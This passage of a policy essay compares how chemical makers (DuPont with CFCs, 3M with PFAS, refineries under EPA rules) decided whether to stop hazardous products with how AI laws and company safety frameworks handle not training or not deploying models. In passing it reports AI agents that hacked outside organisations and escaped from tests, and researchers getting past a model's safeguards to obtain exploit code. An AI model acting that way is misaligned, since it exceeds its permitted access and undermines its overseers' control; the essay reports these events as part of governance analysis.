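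This calculation works for ordinary accidents but not for another Bhopal. Suppose these plants together have a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $50 billion. The average cost would be $500 million a year, more than all the damage EPA counted, yet a ten-year record would contain no such disaster about nine times out of ten. The calculation also counts the 2008 explosion at Institute as two deaths and some damaged equipment, leaving out how close it came to a disaster. EPA acknowledges that its figure omits some kinds of damage. It would still need evidence that the rule makes a disaster less likely, and there is little evidence either way. New Jersey already has similar requirements, but the relevant industries there have at most two accidents a year, too few for EPA to tell whether the requirements work.

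EPA describes hydrogen fluoride as lethal at 30 parts per million and accepts that some refineries have successfully used potentially safer alternatives. But modifying or replacing a unit that uses it can cost $50 million to $900 million, and EPA would leave that decision to the refineries. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) argues that the proposal endangers workers, emergency crews and people living nearby. Those people would bear much of the harm from a large leak, while the refinery would pay to modify or replace the unit.

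EPA has a better argument for starting with new processes. Citing the National Research Council's study, it says the best time to consider an inherently safer design is early, before a company has built a plant around a particular substance. The same is true of a decision to train an AI model, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly review after training has begun. But EPA's proposal would exempt the plants that already hold the largest stocks. A pesticide plant like the one at Institute could keep its existing process for decades without evaluating the alternatives, as the 2024 rule would require it to do.

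## Chemical makers that stopped making a product

Bayer gave up MIC by ending production of the pesticides it made from the chemical. DuPont and 3M gave up much more. DuPont stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are used as refrigerants and propellants and damage the ozone layer. 3M stopped making PFAS, a large family of chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in people's bodies.

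### DuPont's promise

DuPont began selling CFCs in the 1930s, under the name Freon. They were safer than older refrigerants such as ammonia, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluid for electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). But CFCs were a small part of its business. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988. A quarter share would be nearly $700 million, about 2% of DuPont's sales.

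In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

DuPont responded with a newspaper advertisement on 30 June 1975. It said that if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, quotes the advertisement and reports that DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" the following month. Like Anthropic in its 2023 policy, DuPont promised to stop if certain evidence appeared. But DuPont didn't define reputable evidence, and it left itself to judge whether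 the evidence had appeared.

### Thirteen years of waiting

DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Johnson Wax, one of its customers, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other companies followed. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which included both users and makers of CFCs. Linden (1993) explains in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* that small firms from every congressional district could influence lawmakers more than a few chemical giants could.

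In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%. The lower estimate gave DuPont some justification for ending nearly all its research on substitutes, which it expected to be too expensive to compete with CFCs.

DuPont's forecasts are harder to defend. A 1983 report had suggested that ozone loss might be modest if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont's representatives repeatedly told scientific meetings that the market was "mature". In fact, production was growing by roughly 7% a year, fast enough to double in about ten years. Company officials told Linden that they didn't know until 1986 that the market would grow, but Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed the forecasts, later called them lies. Whether or not DuPont was sincere, it was the largest producer of CFCs, and it presented future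 production as a market trend when part of that production would be its own.

### March 1988

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986. A year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s.

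In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists brought together by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and senior managers agreed within a week. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

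The announcement did not close any factories. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, promised an "orderly transition" ending around the turn of the century. In January 1990 DuPont testified that moving the deadline up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991, after more bad news about ozone, DuPont made 1996 its own deadline (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

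### Would others have filled the gap?

DuPont had mostly defended CFCs by pointing to scientific doubt and economic cost. It came closest to arguing that rivals would supply the product anyway in a September 1986 statement that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". The company had some experience to support this. After the American aerosol ban, European makers kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

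But total production fell. By DuPont's account, it stayed below its 1974 peak until at least 1983, so the Europeans had gained a larger share of a smaller market. This is an imperfect test of one company stopping alone, because the American ban removed customers as well as suppliers. If DuPont had closed its plants in 1980, its customers would still have wanted CFCs, and other producers, which had spare capacity, could probably have replaced a good part of the supply.

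The treaty made this much harder by limiting production in every country that joined. It also made substitutes worth selling. DuPont expected them to cost five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, and few customers would pay that while CFCs were cheap and plentiful. Without a treaty, DuPont might also have faced strict rules that applied only in the United States. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA and won a deadline for a decision on domestic production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says the Reagan administration knew such rules would put American companies at a disadvantage. DuPont's support for the treaty depended partly on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

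*Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (McFarland, 2007), given as testimony to Congress, says that DuPont committed itself "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before the treaty's members agreed to a full phase-out. That is true of the announcement, made in March 1988, when the treaty was not yet in force and called for only a 50% cut. But by DuPont's deadline, the law also applied to its rivals in rich countries, so DuPont never had to leave that market to them.

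Competition even helped speed up the decision. A DuPont vice-president, whom Maxwell and Briscoe identify only as Malloy, argued that other producers would publicly abandon CFCs if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. Two of the other four American producers soon announced that they would leave the business too. The German company Hoechst, which earned only 0.5% of its revenue from CFCs, became the first chemical company to stop making them in 1994, ahead of DuPont, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

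In August 1988, however, an official of the air-conditioning industry's trade association suspected that other companies would fill the gap by making CFCs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. He hoped governments would not strengthen the treaty to require a complete phase-out, but they did in 1990, which closed most of the gap he had in mind.

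Many customers also turned out not to need a new supplier. Electronics companies had called the cleaning solvent CFC-113 essential, but they then switched to other cleaning methods or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Other producers did replace these firms to a limited extent. Developing countries could keep using CFCs until 2010, and scientists detected a rise in one of the main CFCs long after the bans. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes how investigators followed clues to illegal production in China. They could find it because the chemical can be detected in the air wherever someone makes it.

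### Science or profit

DuPont's managers attributed the decision to science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week they made the decision. Falkner notes that their account fits the work of scholars such as Peter Haas, who emphasise the role of growing scientific agreement in strengthening the treaty.

Maxwell and Briscoe give a commercial explanation. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profit margins. Substitutes would need advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies could compete, and DuPont was well placed to be one of them. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making the leading substitute. On this view, DuPont made the important decision in 1986, when it backed international limits, and the panel's report only sped things up. Some observers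 add that DuPont's patents on CFCs had expired, but its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this did not influence the company.

Falkner takes a position between the two. He argues that the panel's evidence was not conclusive and did not require any particular response, so DuPont could have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did. In his account, DuPont took the report as a sign of where regulation was heading and acted early to influence it.

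The timing favours the scientific explanation, since DuPont refused to change its position eleven days before the report and changed it nine days after. DuPont also couldn't count on having substitutes. It thought they were at least five years away, and one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. But the commercial explanation better accounts for the years before 1986. When the Academy was predicting severe ozone loss, DuPont had already identified possible substitutes, yet it responded by organising opposition to the EPA. It seems that the prospect of selling substitutes made stopping acceptable to DuPont, and that new evidence determined when it stopped.

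The plan only partly succeeded. Congress taxed the extra profits CFC makers earned from scarcity and restricted some of the substitutes, and the electronics industry stopped buying the products that made up the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

### 3M and PFAS

3M pioneered PFAS in the 1950s. Companies value these chemicals because they resist heat and repel water and grease, and 3M sold them for uses ranging from firefighting foam to electronics. On 20 December 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025 (3M, 2022). It made a weaker commitment about its other products, saying only that it would "work to discontinue" the use of PFAS in them by the same date.

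The PFAS that 3M manufactured brought in about $1.3 billion a year, less than 4% of its total sales. They earned roughly $200 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, a margin of about 16%. 3M expected leaving the business to cost between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion, or about six to eleven years of those earnings, though most of this was accounting losses such as the reduced value of its factories.

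*3M to exit PFAS manufacturing by end of 2025* (WaterTechOnline, 2023) reports that 3M based its decision on an evaluation of "the evolving external landscape", which included accelerating regulation. Several European governments were then preparing a proposal to restrict nearly all PFAS. *3M To Exit PFAS Manufacturing By End Of 2025* (Lotshaw, 2022) adds that the company had faced years of lawsuits from environmental groups and state attorneys general. Unlike DuPont in 1988, 3M did not say that new evidence had changed its mind, and it maintained that its products were "safe for their intended uses". 3M had helped to cause the outside pressures by selling the chemicals, and although it treated them as an external trend, it still chose to stop making PFAS.

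The lawsuits were probably the larger financial threat. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay American water suppliers about $10.3 billion over 13 years, around 50 times what its PFAS manufacturing earned in a year. The payment mostly concerns old pollution, so leaving the business could only limit future claims.

3M met its deadline to stop manufacturing PFAS, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). But it still makes thousands of products containing PFAS, according to *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals.

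### Who supplies PFAS now?

Some of those products will contain PFAS that 3M now buys from other producers because it no longer makes its own. There appear to be no public figures for how much of 3M's $1.3 billion in sales those producers have taken over, how much customers have replaced with other materials, and how much has disappeared.

An earlier exit shows that rivals can step in. In 2000 3M announced that it would phase out two of the best-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS. DuPont, which had been buying PFOA from 3M to make the non-stick coating Teflon, began making its own in North Carolina. The major American users abandoned PFOA only after the EPA brought eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, into a joint programme to eliminate it by 2015.

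DuPont helped to end the production of CFCs when it expected a treaty to restrict its competitors and had substitutes to sell. But it kept PFOA, another hazardous chemical, in production after its supplier had stopped making it. DuPont had a profitable product that depended on PFOA, and no law required it to stop.

### Why liability works slowly

Lawsuits can lead a company to stop making a product even if its rivals continue, because the damages it would owe are reason enough. That makes liability useful where governments cannot agree on a treaty, but it usually takes effect long after the harm has begun. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, find that lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation all failed to deter DuPont from polluting with PFOA.

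Delay alone can make pollution profitable. Suppose that a company could prevent some pollution by spending $60 million now. If it doesn't, it has a 50% chance of paying $1 billion in damages in 30 years. The expected payment is $500 million, but if the company discounts future costs at 8% a year, that is worth only about $50 million today. The company would save $10 million by polluting, even with an accurate forecast of the damages. (These numbers are invented.)

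Governments can act by treaty before victims prove their losses in court. But the Montreal Protocol still came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and DuPont spent most of that time arguing against limits.

DuPont had sold CFCs for more than half a century before it agreed to stop, and 3M had made PFAS for about 70 years, so neither is an example of a company refusing to build a hazardous product. By then, the chemicals had done damage that scientists could measure. Customers had also come to depend on the products. CFC users owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed the chemicals, which gave DuPont a reason to phase them out slowly. A company that never starts has no such customers to supply, but it also has no measured harm to point to when investors ask why it gave up the sales.

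Stopping production also doesn't remove what a company has already sold or spilled. Linden reported in 1993 that CFCs in the atmosphere would keep increasing until at least 2000, however quickly production ended. 3M no longer makes PFAS, but its factories still treat water containing PFAS it made in the past, according to 3M's *Operations and innovation*.

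## What AI laws say about not proceeding

DuPont accepted a phase-out of CFCs once a treaty was set to bind its competitors too. AI developers also object to stopping alone. They have no such treaty, but the European Union and California now regulate them, and New York will from January 2027. A law could forbid a company to proceed with a dangerous model, or only require it to publish a safety plan and follow it.

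### The European test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps people make biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (July 2025) is the part of the code that covers these models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

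Under the chapter, a signatory may continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It does this in four steps:

1. It lists the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and large-scale manipulation of people.
2. For each of those four, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also explains how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable.
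3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its criteria and leaves a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and people may get around the safeguards.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must fix this before proceeding. It has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The chapter therefore names not deploying as an outcome. It doesn't mention abandoning a model for good, but a company that never reached an acceptable result could never go ahead.

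The company must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the chapter sets no maximum level. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the justification before a release, and officials may not read the full report until customers are already using the model. The report is due by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

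The rule is looser during development. A company must fully assess a model before putting it on the market, but until then it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses. It doesn't have to assess a model before training starts. It must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached, and it may base this estimate partly on surveys and forecasts made with other developers. The estimate gives the AI Office some warning. It also lets a company treat its own next model as an external trend, because the company can predict when the model will arrive without explaining why it should build it.

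### How far rivals' models count

The chapter has no equivalent of section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. A signatory has to assess the risks "stemming from the model", which a rival's weaker safeguards don't reduce.

A company can compare its model with another to avoid some work, such as arranging outside evaluations. Its own model must be "similarly safe or safer", which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on tests of dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences. The comparison model can belong to a rival, but only if the company has all the information it would need to assess that model fully, including its weights. The comparison model must also have passed a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the chapter came out. In either case, the company must have no good reason to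 think that model's risks unacceptable, so it can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another that it should know is dangerous.

Rivals matter more for security. A company doesn't have to follow the chapter's rules against theft if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The replacement argument is most convincing here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It would be less convincing if the stolen model were worse in general but better at one dangerous task.

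### From dialogue to recall

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, impose fines, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If a company offers during formal talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

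The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

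Euronews adds that it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. This matters because the strongest powers (restriction, withdrawal and recall) all concern models on the market, and none is an order to stop training. Part of the burden of proof also shifts to the Commission at this stage, since it must identify a breach or a serious risk before it can demand changes. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model by early December 2026.

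### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't forbid any release. Each of these developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could meet all these requirements and still release a model on the same day it publishes an alarming assessment.

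The duty of companies to follow their own frameworks has some force. If a framework includes a promise to pause, as Microsoft's does, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty when the company breaks that promise. But a promise only to "consider" pausing is hard to break, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can also withdraw a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general would have to show that the company had broken its own rules or misled the public, not that its model was too dangerous.

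SB 53 is stricter about the baseline. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The information could come from a textbook, for example, but not from a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's 2023 policy made the same distinction.

A stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

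New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

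Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It replaces much of the original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. The ban on unreasonably risky releases appears to be gone. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is not yet clear whether that office will, or could, set conditions for releasing a model.

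### How OpenAI turned the duties into a process

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026) is both the framework SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one the EU Code requires. It defines three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI reviews the tiers, its safeguards and a safety margin to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, it may treat the model as having reached it, so some uncertainty counts against release.

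If the risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce it. The EU chapter also forbids proceeding with development in this situation, but OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen to development. It says only that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. The process mainly covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight.

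OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework is stricter than its legal document. The legal document's top tier for hacking closely matches the voluntary framework's Critical level, but OpenAI left out the instruction to halt development at that level. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. SB 53's duty to comply therefore appears to cover OpenAI's rule about deployment but not its rule about halting development, although the company is still prohibited from misleading the public about either.

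The legal document brings back persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, because manipulation is one of the four risks the EU chapter requires signatories to cover. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for manipulation, even though the chapter requires measurable ones. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, since signatories must provide an unredacted version.

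OpenAI also measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so rivals' models don't reduce the amount of help it measures. The document has no exception for when rivals have weaker safeguards. If OpenAI invoked section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under this document.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

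The strongest American intervention so far came from export law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

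The order cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

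Both were legally doubtful. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may have lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

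The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied with a marginal risk argument. It found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

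This is a good argument about the particular flaws, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the same abilities from Fable 5's users. A minor bypass is weak evidence that someone will find a worse one. Anthropic also warned that a general standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would follow only if the government applied the standard to every model, including those with much less dangerous abilities.

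On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

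The burden of proof was therefore on Anthropic once the order arrived. The government didn't have to convince a court first, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that such private, one-off orders leave the public and other developers unsure what the threat is, and make it hard for developers to know in advance what would get their own models blocked.

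### Early access and a draft bill

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump set up a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. They don't have to prove that a model is safe, and the government can't use the review to block a release. But a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may find it hard to say no to the government. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners and delayed the full launch. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reports.

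Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

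A court hearing would protect developers from orders like the one in June. But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet. If officials thought a model had a 5% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people over the next two years, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths, yet a judge might reasonably find that no harm was imminent.

### One uncertain model under each rule

Imagine that a company has finished training a model but can't tell from its tests whether the model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. (A drug company in that position would not get approval.)

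| Rule | When it applies | Who has to prove what | Can the company release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | During development, before release and after | The company must justify the risk as acceptable, with a safety margin | Only if it can make that case under its own criteria |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Mainly at release, with some duties for internal use | The state must show that the company broke the law's rules or its own framework | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
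| Export order of June 2026 | After release, in the one case so far | The company must satisfy the government | Not to foreign nationals without a licence |
| Voluntary federal review | Before release | Nobody has to prove anything | Yes |
| Draft bill | When the government can show an imminent risk, so probably near release or after it | The government must convince a court | Yes, unless the government wins |

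The EU Code is the only one of these rules under which a company's own uncertainty should routinely hold back a release, though the company decides how much uncertainty is too much. None of the rules requires a company to justify a model before training it. Congress is considering several other bills, and Axios reports that one proposal is a permanent ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would have to apply before training to work, and a company could not comply by adding safeguards.

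## Where the comparison with drugs and chemicals holds and where it breaks

The four questions from the first section apply to drug makers and chemical plants as well as AI developers. The Anthropic and OpenAI columns in this table describe the companies' voluntary frameworks.

| | Company risk registers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Drug trials | Chemical plants | AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
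| Do they name the firm's own work as a source of the risk? | Sometimes, but often only as "AI advances" | Yes, though one threshold treats AI progress as a trend | Yes | Yes, the trial is about the company's drug | Yes, the hazard is in the plant's own tanks | Yes, the duties concern the developer's own model |
| Do they list not building or not deploying? | General guides allow both, but companies rarely mention either in public | Anthropic must delay in two scenarios involving rivals and may pause in others | OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level, and its chief executive can refuse a release | Yes, at every stage | Safety engineers put removing the hazard first, but US law doesn't require it | The EU Code can rule out both, while California's law rules out neither |
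| Who can choose those outcomes, and on what evidence? | Managers, using scores they assign themselves | Usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, using the company's own report | The chief executive, using the company's own tests, though the board can reverse the decision | The company, the FDA or an ethics board, using trial results | Mostly the company, though the EU decides for some substances after seeing the alternatives | Mostly the company, using its own criteria, though the EU can order a withdrawal after release |
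| Against which baseline do they measure the risk? | The company's own objectives | Absolute risk, though rivals' models can also count | Partly the risk that rivals' models already pose | A placebo or an existing treatment | Other ways of making the product | The EU looks at the model's own risk, and California doesn't let a developer discount it because of rivals' models |

Most answers in the top row are yes. Companies seldom deny that their own products create a risk. External-trend framing has more effect in the lower rows, where a company would have to explain what could make it stop and who would decide.

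Drug trials differ from AI development in that someone who earns nothing from the product can refuse to let it go on sale, and the company has to supply the evidence. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan finds a similar arrangement in nuclear energy, food and aviation, where government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and developers have to show that their products meet it, whereas AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves. American state laws have changed this only a little. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

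Özcan did not study chemical plants, and they fit the pattern less well. The owner of an American plant is mostly free to decide whether to hold a dangerous substance, much as a developer decides whether to train a model. AI developers mostly lack the chemical engineer's habit of asking early on whether a hazard needs to exist at all. But the owners of the plant at Institute knew about that question for decades and still kept large stocks of the dangerous chemical, so the habit offers little protection unless someone can insist on an answer.

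### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how far AI is behind other dangerous industries. They did the work for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They graded 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion.

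Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Copying the best practices would help most with governance, such as risk committees and audits, where the median score was 20% and the best practices together would score 75%. Banks and nuclear operators worked out how to govern risk long ago, and AI companies could adopt their methods now. For analysing and evaluating risk, even the best practices together would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods AI needs may not exist yet.

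To score 100% on one criterion, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't show that its safeguards are good enough. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use. The highest score was 50%, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each received. Google DeepMind and the Korean company Naver got 10%, and Cohere got 0%.

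Some of these scores are debatable. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It still scored twice as high as Microsoft, which promises to pause both development and deployment, at least in the February 2026 version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently.

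The companies did much better on having a process for go/no-go decisions, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. So most can say how they would decide, but few commit to stopping in any particular situation. They also lack numerical limits that could force a decision. None of the 12 states what probability of a disaster of a given size it would accept, and none sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them.

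SaferAI's scoring gives little weight to stopping. The criterion on halting counts for about 3.3% of the final score, because it makes up 20% of a category that is 65% of a section worth a quarter of the total. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped most of its duty to pause. Even if Anthropic's score on this criterion fell from 50% to zero, its total would drop by less than two points. Readers who mainly want to know whether a company would stop will therefore learn more from its score on that criterion than from the ranking.

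The study also grades documents, and a company can fail to do what its document promises. xAI committed itself to sharing test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. And SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. (The researchers disclose this.)

### "The discipline to stop"

In 2025, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, published a harsher criticism, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Collman, Rogero and Brewer speak for themselves in the paper, not for the institute. They reviewed five frameworks, including OpenAI's first, which the company has since replaced.

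Their main complaint is that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each one, but never estimate the total risk. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where it helps to avoid the mines you can detect, but you also have to allow for the ones you can't. Anthropic, for example, said it would make a convincing case that it had not left out any substantial threat, yet its commitments excluded highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand that danger well enough.

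None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a way of calculating that risk. NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. Collman and colleagues want developers to do the same and to have "the discipline to stop" when the estimate is too high. They also noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A company that has not planned for a pause will find it harder to choose one, even if its framework allows it.

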